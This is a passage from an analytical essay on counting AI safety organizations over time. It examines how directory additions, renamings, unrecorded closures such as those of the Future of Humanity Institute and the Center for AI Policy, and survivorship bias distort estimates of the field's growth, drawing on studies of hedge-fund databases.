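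Neither rate necessarily describes new organizations. The Tarbell Center, which trains and funds journalists covering AI, was missing when the second version of the map came out. When a commenter asked about this four days later, Robertson replied that the omission was unintentional, that Tarbell had been in the site's separate directory of funders, and that it was now on the map too. Comparing copies of the map from before and after that exchange would show Tarbell as a new organization, although it already existed.

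Additions like this seem to be common, and they favor groups that publicize themselves. Robertson added Aether, a group doing research on AI agents, after it posted an update on its work in July 2025. A team that never posts on the forums can work for years before a map's editors hear of it. Using copies of the map to date that team would give the date of its discovery rather than its founding, much as using a tax register gives the date of a nonprofit's exemption.

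Copies of the map made closer together in time are easier to compare. In the first seven categories alphabetically, from advocacy to forecasting, the map had 121 entries on 7 March 2026 and 122 on 25 March. The only addition was a blog by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about forecasting AI, and no entries had disappeared. But over those 18 days Geodesic was renamed Geodesic Research, and Frontier AI Research in Argentina was renamed Frontier AI Safety Research. A program that compared only names would report three additions and two removals, and so would count two closures that never happened.

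### Falling job starts on AI Watch

Issa Rice's AI Watch is a directory of people as well as organizations, so it has a feature that the map lacks: dates. Rice and his contributors record when people started and left their jobs. A simple chart of those dates would suggest that the field stopped growing shortly before ChatGPT and then went into decline:

| Year | Jobs started | Jobs ended | Difference |
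|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 841 | 388 | 453 |
| 2019 | 872 | 316 | 556 |
| 2020 | 876 | 308 | 568 |
| 2021 | 931 | 310 | 621 |
| 2022 | 717 | 315 | 402 |
| 2023 | 534 | 210 | 324 |
| 2024, to 16 June | 32 | 28 | 4 |

Recorded job starts fell by 43 percent between 2021 and 2023, almost certainly because of the data entry. Even if the drop were real, the field would still have grown, but more slowly, because more jobs started than ended in every year.

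Thirty-two job starts in five and a half months of 2024 would be about 70 in a full year, 87 percent fewer than in 2023. Hiring in AI safety did not fall nearly that much, so the 2024 count must be missing many job starts. McAleese's 2025 table lists 15 technical organizations founded in 2024, and their founders alone would account for a good part of 70 jobs.

The number of recorded departures supports the same conclusion. It fell by a third from 2022 to 2023, and recorded hires fell too. If organizations had been shrinking in 2023, departures should have risen, or at least not fallen much. Both counts fall when contributors stop updating an organization's page, because they then record neither hires nor departures.

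Rice lists 363 people at OpenAI, for example, including some who had left for Anthropic, such as Daniela Amodei and Tom Brown. Even with former staff included, the list must have missed most of OpenAI's growth to about 3,000 employees.

Contributors to AI Watch enter everything by hand, following instructions to look for old versions of an organization's staff page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of websites, and to check LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook. That takes time, and there was little money for it. Rice explained on the site that the funder at the time was mostly paying for updates to organizations already listed and for adding some new effective altruist organizations. The first staff of a new AI safety group could easily be missing for years.

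A lag of this kind produces the pattern in the table. If the true number of hires had stayed at 931 a year, Rice's database would contain 77 percent of the hires from 2022, 57 percent from 2023 and under 8 percent from early 2024. If hiring grew, the shares are even lower. The 1,109 jobs without a start date could also reverse the fall, since 2023 would match 2021 if only 397 of them began that year.

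For each organization in the database, contributors enter the date of the last major data update. They use this date mainly to catch mistakes, through a built-in check that lists organizations with a job that started or ended after it. An analyst could also use it to leave out the years for which an organization's data are incomplete. If contributors last updated a group in March 2022, its hires would count only through 2021. Dividing the remaining hires by the number of organizations covered in each year would give a much fairer trend, though new groups would still be missing.

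AI Watch's total of 155 has different problems as a count of organizations. The site includes people's other employers, such as Smith College, the University of Padova and the French engineering school AgroParisTech, and these are probably part of the 155. Some institutions are also listed under more than one name. Oxford appears as both "University of Oxford" and "Oxford University", and the Australian National University appears with and without "The". The standard checks cover duplicate people and jobs, but not duplicate organizations.

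The dates can look more exact than they are because the database rejects any date without a month and a day. A contributor who knows only that somebody joined in 2016 must make up the rest or leave the field empty. Rice's instructions also include a query for a separate donations database, which handles this better. It has fields for an organization's launch date, the date's precision, its source and the organization's former name. A list with those four fields would avoid many of the difficulties with McAleese's founding years.

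### When the editor changes

Comparing two different lists is riskier than comparing two copies of the same one. AI Watch in June 2024 and the AISafety.com map in March 2026 illustrate this. Rice's table of people with several affiliations includes the following four organizations, none of which was among the map's active entries 21 months later:

| Organization on AI Watch | Likely reason for its absence from the map |
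|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | It closed in 2024 |
| Encultured AI | Unclear; McAleese's 2025 list omits it too, without recording a closure |
| GoodAI | Different selection; McAleese's 2025 list has it as active |
| Center for Applied Rationality | Different scope; it teaches reasoning skills |

Counting all four absences as closures would be right in one case and possibly two. Other apparent changes are only changes of name. AI Watch lists the field's largest funder as Open Philanthropy, while the map uses its new name, Coefficient Giving.

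Similar lists existed long before 2023, but they covered existential risks of all kinds. *The map of x-risk-preventing organizations, people and internet resources* mentions three: a directory by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute from 2012 and 2013, a list by Stuart Armstrong from 2014 and a map by Andrew Critch from 2015. Many links in the first had stopped working by the time of the post. The post favors Critch's map but objects that it ignored organizations with a different view of what the risks were, and aims to be more complete. Counts from these four lists, in date order, would rise even if nobody had founded anything in the meantime, because a new editor often tries to fill the gaps in the last list.

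Some directories give founding years but no closures. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* marks all 117 of its entries as active, so it can be used to count foundings per year only for organizations that survived. It also includes two maps of the field, described in its notes as doing no safety work themselves.

Repeated surveys by the same people are better. In 2017, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute counted 45 projects trying to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across many kinds of problems. He repeated the survey in 2020 with McKenna Fitzgerald and Aaron Boddy, and they counted 72 active projects. They also tracked projects that had become inactive, which most maps of AI safety do poorly. Still, the increase of 27 isn't the number of new projects, because more than 27 had to be added to make up for those that had stopped, and the second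 search may have found older projects that the first one missed.

Yearly reviews come closer to a record made at the time. A forum author called Larks compared AI safety charities every year from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between them. A charity that Larks discussed in 2017 was known by then, whatever founding year a later list gives it. But because the reviews were for donors, a group that had plenty of money or belonged to a company could disappear from them and carry on working, so its last appearance is only a reason to check whether it closed.

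Founding years help separate real growth from better searching. Suppose a map goes from 100 organizations to 150, an apparent growth of 50 percent, with 60 additions and 10 removals. Of the additions, 25 were founded after the first version and 35 before it. Of the removals, six had closed and four had never fitted the definition. The first version should therefore have listed 131 organizations, which is the original 100 minus the four that didn't belong plus the 35 that the compiler had missed. Growth from 131 to 150 is under 15 percent.

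That is still slightly too high. The 35 older organizations were found because they survived until the second copy. Others were probably just as obscure when the editor made the first copy but closed before anybody noticed them, and they belong in the earlier total too. If there were 10 of these, the field grew from 141 organizations to 150, or about 6 percent.

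## How the Future of Humanity Institute and other groups closed

Someone has to investigate a group missing from a map or review to confirm that it has closed, and few closures have left enough evidence for that. The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford is the best documented.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years, to study big questions about humanity's future. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, its home within the university, froze FHI's fundraising and hiring. In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. FHI closed on 16 April 2024 and replaced its website with a short statement about what had happened.

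Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, also wrote a history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). It gives the same dates in almost the same words, so it is hardly independent confirmation. *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, is more independent because Ough interviewed former staff and put questions to the university. He dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and adds that FHI sometimes negotiated exceptions.

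### The decline after 2020

In its first years, FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director. Just before the pandemic, it had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. By June 2022, according to Ough, its headcount had fallen to its 2017 level. Some of that decline was not a loss to the field, because FHI's largest team had left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

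A hiring freeze was especially damaging to FHI because its staff had two- or three-year contracts. Sandberg guesses that about 30 percent of them were offered extensions. At that rate, an institute with 40 people on three-year contracts would have 12 left after three years if it could not replace anyone. FHI could therefore have lost most of its staff to the freeze before anyone decided to close it.

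FHI kept working. Its researchers co-wrote a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks in 2021, and its list of key papers includes one from 2023 on consciousness in AI. But FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so a compiler who took an outdated website as a sign of closure would have dated the closure about two years too early.

### 2020, 2023 or 2024

If closure means the end of an organization's work, April 2024 is the right date. The other two years mark the start of the decline and the decision to end it. Here is what each would do to the number of active technical organizations in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*:

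| Year used for FHI's end | End of 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 13 | 15 | 24 | 38 | 48 | 61 |
| 2023 | 13 | 16 | 25 | 39 | 48 | 61 |
| 2024 | 13 | 16 | 25 | 39 | 49 | 61 |

The choice of date matters most for 2020, when the field's calculated growth is 15 percent with the earliest date and 23 percent with either of the others. It makes almost no difference to the fitted growth rate from 2010 to 2025, which is 24 percent with all three dates.

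The closure rate is more sensitive to the date given for FHI's closure. McAleese recorded only three closures, all in 2024, so moving FHI's to another year lowers the 2024 rate from about 6 percent to about 4 percent of the organizations active at the start of the year.

FHI's starting date affects the growth rate more than its closing date does. In its first years the institute worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs to improve memory or concentration. Sandberg writes that its turn toward AI began around January 2011, when it held its first conference explicitly on AI. It hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. If we count FHI from 2011, for the same reason that we might count MIRI from 2005, the field has two organizations at the end of 2010 instead of three, and the fitted growth rate rises from 24 to 25 percent.

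A count of staff should show FHI's decline better than a count of organizations, but McAleese's count does not show the institute's growth or decline because he assumed constant staff sizes. His model has 10 people working on AI safety at FHI in 2006, 2019 and 2023, although the whole institute had a director and three researchers in 2006.

### What Oxford has explained

In its public statement, Oxford said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the reason the university gave him was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute.

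Bostrom also asked whether an old email of his had contributed to the closure. In January 2023 he had published the email, a racist message he wrote in 1996, with an apology, because he had learned that someone else was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. By Bostrom's account, it also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure.

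Oxford has not contradicted him but has confirmed little. It answered Ough's detailed questions with the same public statement, and the chair of the Philosophy Faculty declined an interview. The university still has not publicly explained the 2020 freeze, which probably did more damage than the final decision.

Everyone from FHI whom Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty wanted to hold them back. Sandberg describes the final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". After the funder and the university had approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account.

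This account comes from one side of the dispute, though the same people also blame FHI. Sandberg thinks it put too little effort into its relationship with the Faculty, made serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of the university, and did not adapt its informal structure well enough as it grew. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that FHI had repeatedly and seriously harmed itself by being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had set up its program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter criticizing Bostrom's management. Ough also notes that, as of November 2024, the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable center, had survived the same Faculty's bureaucracy. He describes it as less zany and easier for other academics to understand.

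The university's explanation and the staff's could both be true. FHI had outgrown the Faculty that was supposed to run it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. A small administration could well have been unable to manage such an institute and also glad to see it close.

FHI did not close for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had granted it £13.3 million in 2018, and a large part of that was still unspent when it closed, because the Faculty had little capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring altogether. The closure is therefore not evidence that donors were losing interest in AI safety.

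### The same people elsewhere

Most of FHI's well-known researchers continued similar work. Toby Ord went to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance, and Eric Drexler also continued to work on it. Sandberg joined the new Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research. FHI's closure in April 2024 therefore reduced the number of organizations by one but might hardly have changed the number of researchers.

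The replacement can also be founded before the closure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 2022 as the founding year of Aligned AI, a startup Armstrong co-founded. For about two years, the table therefore includes both FHI and a company co-founded by someone who had left it. This is correct because both were operating, but part of the field's growth in 2022 consisted of people leaving an institute that could not replace them.

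Another entry probably counts the same work twice. The table dates Truthful AI, a research group led by Owain Evans, to 2016. FHI's list of key papers includes two with Evans as first author, from 2017 and 2021. That founding date looks more like the start of Evans's own research in the field than the start of a separate organization. If so, the count for 2016 should be nine instead of ten, and Truthful AI should be counted in the year Evans's group became independent.

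FHI's senior staff discussed leaving the university, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or moving to the Faculty of Physics. If one of these plans had succeeded, the same people would have gone on working under the same name. The data would then include no closure for FHI, and the active count at the end of 2024 would have been 62 instead of 61.

### Other ways to end

MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would prioritize policy and public communication over technical research. It did not close, so McAleese's closing date for it belongs only in a count of technical groups. He lists MIRI twice, with 10 FTEs before the change and five after, but it is unclear from his tables whether five people left or he used different guesses.

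MIRI's shift from mainly research to mainly policy work can reasonably be dated to 2024, but no single event marks it. The AISafety.com map avoids the problem by giving MIRI one entry in several categories, which in March 2026 were governance, advocacy and conceptual research.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists Sam Bowman's group at New York University as its third closure, with dates of 2022 to 2024. Bowman left the university and now works at Anthropic. A professor's group can end when the professor leaves or much later, when the last student graduates. The AISafety.com map still listed the group as active in March 2026. The 2024 closure date is probably more accurate, though confirming it would require a list of the group's members and their later jobs.

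A professor who moves can also take the group along. McAleese lists David Krueger's group under Cambridge, but it appears on the map at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. A compiler who searched by university would record a closure in Cambridge and a founding in Montreal, even though the lab had moved. Tracking the professor instead avoids this error. It also works for Bowman, provided the compiler counts his move as a closure without a new founding, since Anthropic already has a row.

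Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to use AI for careful reasoning, and it built Elicit, an AI assistant for researchers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023. The work continued, so this was not a closure in the ordinary sense. If a company that sells a research assistant counts as an AI safety organization, Ought and Elicit should be treated as one organization with a new legal form. Otherwise, the change should be recorded as an exit from the field in 2023, even though nobody necessarily lost a job.

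Neither name is in McAleese's 2025 tables. The AISafety.com map still listed Ought as a research lab in March 2026, more than two years after the conversion.

Encultured AI dropped out of the lists without a recorded closure, so it can only be counted as possibly dormant. It may have closed, or changed its business and left the field, or an editor may have removed it from the lists. An empty staff page or a company register without recent accounts would be better evidence of dormancy.

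Until someone finds evidence of whether Encultured AI has closed, a compiler can record the last date it was known to be active and leave the closing date open. The compiler can then calculate the closure rate twice, once counting the company as closed and once as active. Choosing one status without evidence would make the data look more complete than they are.

### A closure for lack of money

The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit that lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws, left a much clearer record than Encultured AI. Its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025. He said the center's usual donors would no longer fund it and it would have to shut down unless it raised new money within 30 days.

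The Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77* announced that the organization was closing after two years because it lacked funding. The newsletter mentions quarterly results that Nvidia published on 28 May 2025, so the announcement must date from that day or soon after. Closures rarely have a public warning, a deadline and a final notice within such a short period, whereas FHI's decline took more than three years.

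A lack of funding was the immediate cause of the center's closure, but perhaps not the only one. The center had also made hiring mistakes, and some advocates complained that donors favored research over lobbying. Such a closure could mean that donors had less to give or that they preferred to fund other groups.

Even this closure was not quite final, because the center hoped that new donations might revive it and left open the possibility of supporting a few small projects. Closure is still the better description, since its normal work had ended. If it reopened in 2027 with the same name and purpose, a compiler should mark the years in between as inactive instead of listing a second organization founded in 2027.

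The center is missing from McAleese's non-technical table, which he published only about four months later. Adding it would raise the number of non-technical foundings in 2023 from seven to eight and record one closure in 2025, but the active count for September 2025 would stay at 45. The omission is a simple case of survivorship bias, since the table counts the surviving organizations but leaves out one that had opened and closed.

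Robertson and the other editors of the AISafety.com map created its graveyard to keep discontinued projects visible. By March 2026 the map's active entries no longer included FHI or the Center for AI Policy, which had announced their closures, but still included Bowman's group and Ought, which had ended more gradually. Four cases are too few to prove much, but editors probably miss quiet endings more often than public ones.

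The table puts these cases together with a team inside OpenAI, which no list of organizations would normally include.

| Group | Start | End | Reason given | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | 16 April 2024 | Oxford lacked the capacity to manage it, according to Bostrom | Former staff's research elsewhere; Centre for the Governance of AI |
| MIRI as a technical research group | 2000 | 2024 | Priority for policy and communication | MIRI itself |
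| Bowman's group at New York University | 2022 | 2024 | None in McAleese's table | Bowman's work at Anthropic |
| Ought | 2018 or earlier | 2023, if conversion counts | Elicit became a company | Elicit |
| Encultured AI | 2022 | Unknown | None in McAleese's lists | Unknown |
| Center for AI Policy | 2023 | About the end of May 2025 | Lack of funding | Possibly a few small projects |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | July 2023 | May 2024 | Its leaders left and OpenAI moved the work to other teams | Safety research at OpenAI and elsewhere |

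### Safety teams inside companies

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* shows none of this. Neither of its two rows for OpenAI has a closing year, which is correct because OpenAI did not close. The analysis counts a team's start as a founding and its end as a closure only if the team has its own row.

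New York University remains open, but the table records the end of Bowman's five-person group there because McAleese listed it separately. He also gave Meta's safety team its own row, so if Meta dissolved that team, a later edition could record a closure. The same decision at OpenAI would leave the count unchanged. This difference comes from how McAleese divided up the host organizations, not from how much research stopped.

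The dissolution of the Superalignment team may have increased the number of organizations. In June 2024 Sutskever announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which is on the AISafety.com map. Anyone who counts the company as an AI safety organization would record one founding and no closures from the episode. Leike went to Anthropic, which was already on the lists, so his move did not change the count.

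Staff numbers help with this problem if somebody collects them every year. The map's description of OpenAI includes an estimate that roughly half of the company's safety researchers left during 2024. McAleese's model cannot show such a loss because it assumes that staff sizes stay constant. If OpenAI had 30 safety researchers at the end of 2023 and 15 two years later, the model would put 15 people there in both years, and also in 2016. The departures would lower the estimates for past years instead of appearing as a fall.

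A separate list of teams, with their host companies and their start and end dates, would show these changes. It would include the Superalignment team, which lasted about ten months, in the count for the end of 2023 but not for the end of 2024. The list would need its own closure rate, because companies rename, merge and split teams far more often than donors or universities close institutes, and the people involved may continue the same research without a break. Counting every reorganization as a closure would make safety research inside companies look much less stable than it is.

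## How much missing closures distort the growth rate

Adding one missing organization, the Center for AI Policy, to McAleese's 2025 data would hardly change the growth rate. Such omissions distort the rate more over a long period, because an organization founded in 2012 has had more time to close than one founded in 2022. A list of the organizations that exist today therefore omits a larger share of the field's early members than of its recent ones, which makes the field seem to have started smaller and grown faster than it did.

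### Why a list of survivors grows too fast

Suppose that foundings grow at a continuous rate g and that every organization, whatever its age, closes at the same continuous rate h. A compiler finds all the organizations active today but none of those that have closed. An organization that was active t years ago has a probability of e^(−ht) of still being active, and therefore of being on the list. This gives

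listed count for t years ago = real active count t years ago × e^(−ht)

When both rates are constant, the real count of active organizations grows at the rate g, as foundings do. The factor e^(−ht) grows at the rate h as the years approach the present. The listed count is the product of the two, so it grows at g + h.

If h is 5 percent a year, the factor for ten years ago is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and the list has only 61 percent of the groups that were active then. This table assumes that g is 20 percent and that the field has 100 groups today:

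| Years ago | Groups really active | Groups on the list | Share listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 47% |
| 10 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 61% |
| 5 | 36.8 | 28.7 | 78% |
| 2 | 67.0 | 60.7 | 90% |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |

(Continuous rates are a little lower than the yearly percentages they produce. Continuous growth of 20 percent adds 22 percent in a year, and 25 percent adds 28.)

Checking the list against the current field would not reveal the problem, because the list is complete for the present. The error also doesn't depend on how fast the field grows. In the invented Field B, five of 20 organizations closed every year and five new ones replaced them, so the field never grew. If old and new organizations were equally likely to close, a list of the survivors would still show continuous growth of 25 percent a year.

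Compilers usually know about some closures, which reduces the error. If the compiler in the example had recorded half of the closures, the list would include about 80 percent of the groups active ten years ago, made up of the 61 percent that survived and half of the 39 percent that closed.

### Late discovery pulls the other way

Some groups are discovered late, so lists miss a larger share of recent groups than of old ones, which makes growth look too slow. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of groups grew by 16 percent a year in McAleese's first list and by 25 percent a year in his second. About 8 percent of groups would have to close unrecorded each year to cancel this difference, though part of the difference comes from the wider definition he used in 2025.

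Missing closures and missing recent foundings can nearly cancel out in the average growth rate and still distort the growth curve. In the field from the table, groups founded in the last three years make up 53 percent of the total. If the compiler also misses half of these, the list has 74 groups instead of 100. It then shows growth of 25 percent a year until three years ago and 15 percent a year since, although real growth was 20 percent throughout. The list's ten-year average of 22 percent is nearly right, but its curve would lead readers to conclude that growth had slowed.

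### The closure rate in the 2025 table

The formula needs a closure rate, which *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* doesn't give. We can calculate one from the technical table by counting the years from each group's founding to its closure, or to 2025 if it hasn't closed. The 69 groups had three closures in 277 organization-years, or 1.1 percent a year. One of the three is MIRI, which changed its work and carried on. If that isn't counted as a closure, there were two in 278 organization-years, or 0.7 percent a year.

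Three closures are too few to estimate the closure rate precisely. Even if McAleese had missed none, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 3.2 percent.

All three closures are from 2024, which is more suspicious than their number. The table has no closures in the 216 organization-years before that, when a rate of 5 percent a year would have produced about 11. It seems more likely that McAleese, searching in 2025, found only recent closures than that no technical group closed in the field's first two decades. Starting the calculation in 2022 leaves 149 organization-years and raises the annual closure rate to 2.0 percent.

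### Hedge funds

Finance researchers have measured the same problem in data on investment funds. Brown, Goetzmann and colleagues (1992), in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies*, showed that leaving out failed mutual funds can inflate the average return and make past returns seem to predict future ones. The second effect arises because a risky fund that survived probably did well in both the earlier and later periods, while the risky funds that did badly are missing from the data.

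The problem is worse for hedge funds, which are private investment funds for wealthy people and institutions. Many are based offshore, which makes it much harder to collect data on them (Fung and Hsieh, 2000, *Performance Characteristics of Hedge Funds and Commodity Funds*). Hedge funds choose whether to report to commercial databases. Reporting helps them attract investors, so a failed fund has little reason to keep reporting.

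Liang (2000), in *Hedge Funds*, compared two of these databases, from Hedge Fund Research (HFR) and TASS. Both had begun keeping records of dissolved funds in 1994, but TASS had many more of them:

| | HFR | TASS |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the data | July 1997 | July 1998 |
| Funds | 1,162 | 1,627 |
| Dissolved funds | 110 (9.5%) | 426 (26.2%) |
| Average closure rate since 1994 | 2.72% a year | 8.3% a year |
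| Error in the average return if only survivors count | 0.6 points a year | 2.24 points a year |

Judged by the HFR data alone, hedge funds would have seemed three times as durable as they do in the TASS data. TASS's extra year of data explains little of the gap, because in 1996, which both databases cover, the closure rate was 6.15 percent in HFR and 13.36 percent in TASS. Liang also found that TASS often approached funds for their data, especially new funds, while HFR's representatives seldom did.

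Most of the dissolved funds that TASS recorded, 343 of the 426, were not in HFR's database at all. Another 49 were in it but listed as live. Nineteen of these had closed in or after the month of HFR's data, so their HFR status may have been correct at the time. The other 30 had stopped reporting returns earlier, in both databases, but HFR still classified them as live. The AISafety.com map's entries for Ought and Bowman's group look like the same mistake.

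Neither database had any dissolved funds from before 1994, so both gave a closure rate of zero for the earlier years. Ackermann, McEnally and Ravenscraft had earlier used data from 1988 to 1995 and estimated the error in returns at only 0.16 points a year. Liang thought the lack of dissolved funds before 1994 could have made their estimate too low, although they had also used a different method. McAleese's table likewise has no closures before 2024. If it missed closures in the same proportion as HFR did compared with TASS, its closure rate of 1.1 percent would become 3.3 percent.

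Founding dates were unreliable even in data that companies sold. Of the 465 funds listed in both databases, only 69 percent had the same founding date in each.

Leaving out closures affects an average return differently from a growth rate, though. *Welcome to the Dark Side*, a study of hedge funds from 1994 to 2001, found that many closed but that leaving them out overstated the average return by only about 2 points a year, because the closed funds had not done much worse than the survivors. (For small, young and indebted funds, it was 4 to 6 points.) Each closed group left out of a count of organizations lowers the count by one, however similar it was to the survivors.

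Fung and Hsieh suggested looking at funds that invest in other hedge funds instead of relying on the databases. When a hedge fund fails, the loss lowers the return of any fund that invested in it, even if no database ever listed the failed fund. A donor's record of past grants could similarly show AI safety groups that have since closed, because the grants stay in the accounts. Groups that never got a grant would still be missing.

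### Following the groups from 2022

Researchers can also start with an old list and find out what happened to everything on it. Elton, Gruber and Blake did this in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance* (1995) for all the mutual funds that existed at the end of 1976. When a fund merged with another, they used the terms of the merger to calculate what its investors received, which kept the fund in the data.

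For AI safety, the staff table in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* can serve as the old list. It names 21 technical groups, which McAleese chose without knowing which would last. Three years later, his 2025 table listed 17 of them without a closing year and three as closed (FHI, MIRI's technical research and Bowman's group). It omitted Encultured AI.

Encultured's chief executive, Andrew Critch, may have moved on to other work. An undated career profile on The Org, *Andrew Critch*, lists him as running Encultured since December 2021 and a second company, HealthcareAgents, since January 2024. This does not prove that Encultured closed, but if Encultured has turned to health care, a count of AI safety groups should treat it as having left the field.

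The closure rate depends on what one decides about MIRI and Encultured:

| | Encultured still active | Encultured gone by early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI continued | 2 of 21 closed, 3.3% a year | 3 of 21 closed, 5.1% a year |
| MIRI's technical group closed | 3 of 21 closed, 5.1% a year | 4 of 21 closed, 7.0% a year |

Because the sample is so small, three closures among 21 groups in three years are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 to 14 percent a year. The sample also includes only groups that McAleese had heard of in 2022, and obscure ones may well close more often. There is little later evidence. Failure First's *Conjecture*, a directory entry last checked on 22 March 2026, lists the company as active, but the directory lists every entry that way.

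The middle figure, about 5 percent, uses the same three closures as the 1.1 percent from the 2025 table, but divides them by about 59 organization-years instead of 277. The 59 is the right number to use, for a reason Yang and Aldrich (2017) explain in *“The liability of newness” revisited*, a study of new businesses. A sample drawn some time after the businesses began has too many "hardy" ones, because the others have already failed. Their solution is to leave a business out of the calculation until researchers start observing it, which here means counting only the time after September 2022. MIRI's first 22 years are no evidence of how often groups closed in that period, since a group that had closed in 2007 would probably never have reached McAleese's list.

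The 2025 table includes 19 groups that were founded by the end of 2022 but have no row of their own in the 2022 post, and none of them has a closing year. At the closure rate of the original 21, nearly three of these groups would be expected to have closed, and the chance of none closing would be about 5 percent. A likely explanation is that he found them in 2025 because they were still operating.

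*Hidden Survivorship in Hedge Fund Returns* (Aggarwal and Jorion, 2010) found the same thing in TASS, the better of Liang's two databases. TASS had merged with another database, Tremont, and about 60 percent of the funds added between April 1999 and November 2001 probably came from a group limited to funds still operating on 31 March 1999. Their past returns were added too, so they looked like ordinary older funds, but the group excluded every fund that had failed before that date. From 1994 to 2001, these survivors returned on average over 5 percentage points a year more than the other funds in the sample. Recording closures carefully from a given year onward therefore doesn't prevent this bias when older organizations are added later.

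The 19 groups may be the survivors of a slightly larger number. If about three others closed unnoticed, the active count for the end of 2022 would be about 42 instead of 39.

### Do new organizations fail more often?

So far, this section has used the same closure rate for organizations of every age. In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that new organizations are more likely to fail because their members are often strangers who have to learn to work together, find money quickly and cope with a difficult environment. He called this the liability of newness. Several later studies found instead that the risk of failure starts low, rises and then falls. On this view, new organizations can survive at first on what they started with, and the risk rises as that runs out.

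Yang and Aldrich thought the studies disagreed partly because nearly all of them used business registers and so missed the earliest failures. They used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 for people who were starting a business, then interviewed the founders every year until 2011. About half of the 1,030 ventures had ended by then. The failure rate was 3.1 percent a month at the beginning and about half that by the 40th month, with no sign of an initial period of low failure. An earlier study of companies registered in Munich had found a peak of 1.8 percent a month.

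Even a closure rate of 1.5 percent a month is about 16 percent a year. The technical groups founded since 2021 in McAleese's table have existed for a combined 112 years. At that rate, about 20 of them would have closed, but the table lists one closure, Bowman's group.

But most of these ventures were hardly comparable to an AI safety group. They had 1.73 owners on average, more than half had only one, and many founders of such businesses have another full-time job. The survey counts someone who gives up on a business idea after four months as a failure, whereas a research group usually gets onto a list only once it has a website, some money and somebody working for it. The registered companies in Munich are a better match because they had also got past the first stage, though they had to find customers instead of donors. The 8.3 percent a year for hedge funds in TASS may be closer still,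 but hedge funds close mainly because of poor returns, and research groups don't publish a monthly figure that their backers can use to decide when to leave.

The survey also suggests that missing closures and late discovery are connected. Ventures were more likely to survive if their founders went on to raise more money, set up routines and gain public recognition, for example by registering with the government or joining a trade association. Those steps also make an organization easier to find. Compilers therefore probably overlook the groups most likely to close, so a closure rate based on well-known groups is too low for the field as a whole.

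If new groups do close more often, a list of survivors gets the timing of growth wrong as well as the rate. Suppose groups close at 15 percent a year for their first three years and at 3 percent after that, while foundings grow steadily at 20 percent. The list shows the active count growing by 23 percent a year until three years ago and by 27 percent since, so the field's growth seems to speed up when it has actually been steady. If new groups instead had a honeymoon period in which they closed less often, the apparent growth would slow a little at the end.

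Grants could easily produce a honeymoon, an early period with few closures, in AI safety, because a group with two years of funding has no pressing reason to close in the first. The Center for AI Policy lasted about two years, but that is only one case. Le Mens, Hannan and Pólos (2011) showed that a single model can produce the different patterns of closure rates by age. The pattern depends on how well organizations perform just after founding and how their performance then changes, which in turn depends on how much competition they face. There is no standard curve to apply to AI safety groups, and there are too few groups to estimate one.

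### Why the table has so few closures

The field's youth explains why there are few closures in total, since 30 of the 69 technical groups date from 2023 or later. It doesn't explain a low closure rate per organization-year, because that measure already accounts for how long each group has existed. If Stinchcombe was right that new organizations fail more often, a young field should have a higher rate than an old one. Youth would explain a low rate only if new organizations have a honeymoon period in which they rarely close, and the rate would then rise once that period ended.

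Generous funding is a more plausible explanation. In 2022 McAleese expected the field to keep growing partly because donations were rising, and donors with plenty of money can keep a weak group going. In that case the low closure rate would be real. But funding doesn't easily explain why three of the 21 groups from 2022 closed while none of the 19 he found later did, since there is no obvious reason why donors would have treated the second set better.

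Some groups may be less likely to close because they belong to a university, which pays the professor whether or not a grant comes through. About ten of the 19 are university groups, most led by one professor, which may partly explain why none of the 19 has closed. But among the 2022 groups, two of the eight at universities ended (FHI and Bowman's), while the only recorded closure among the other 13 is MIRI's change of direction. A university position protects the professor better than the group, which may end when the professor takes another job.

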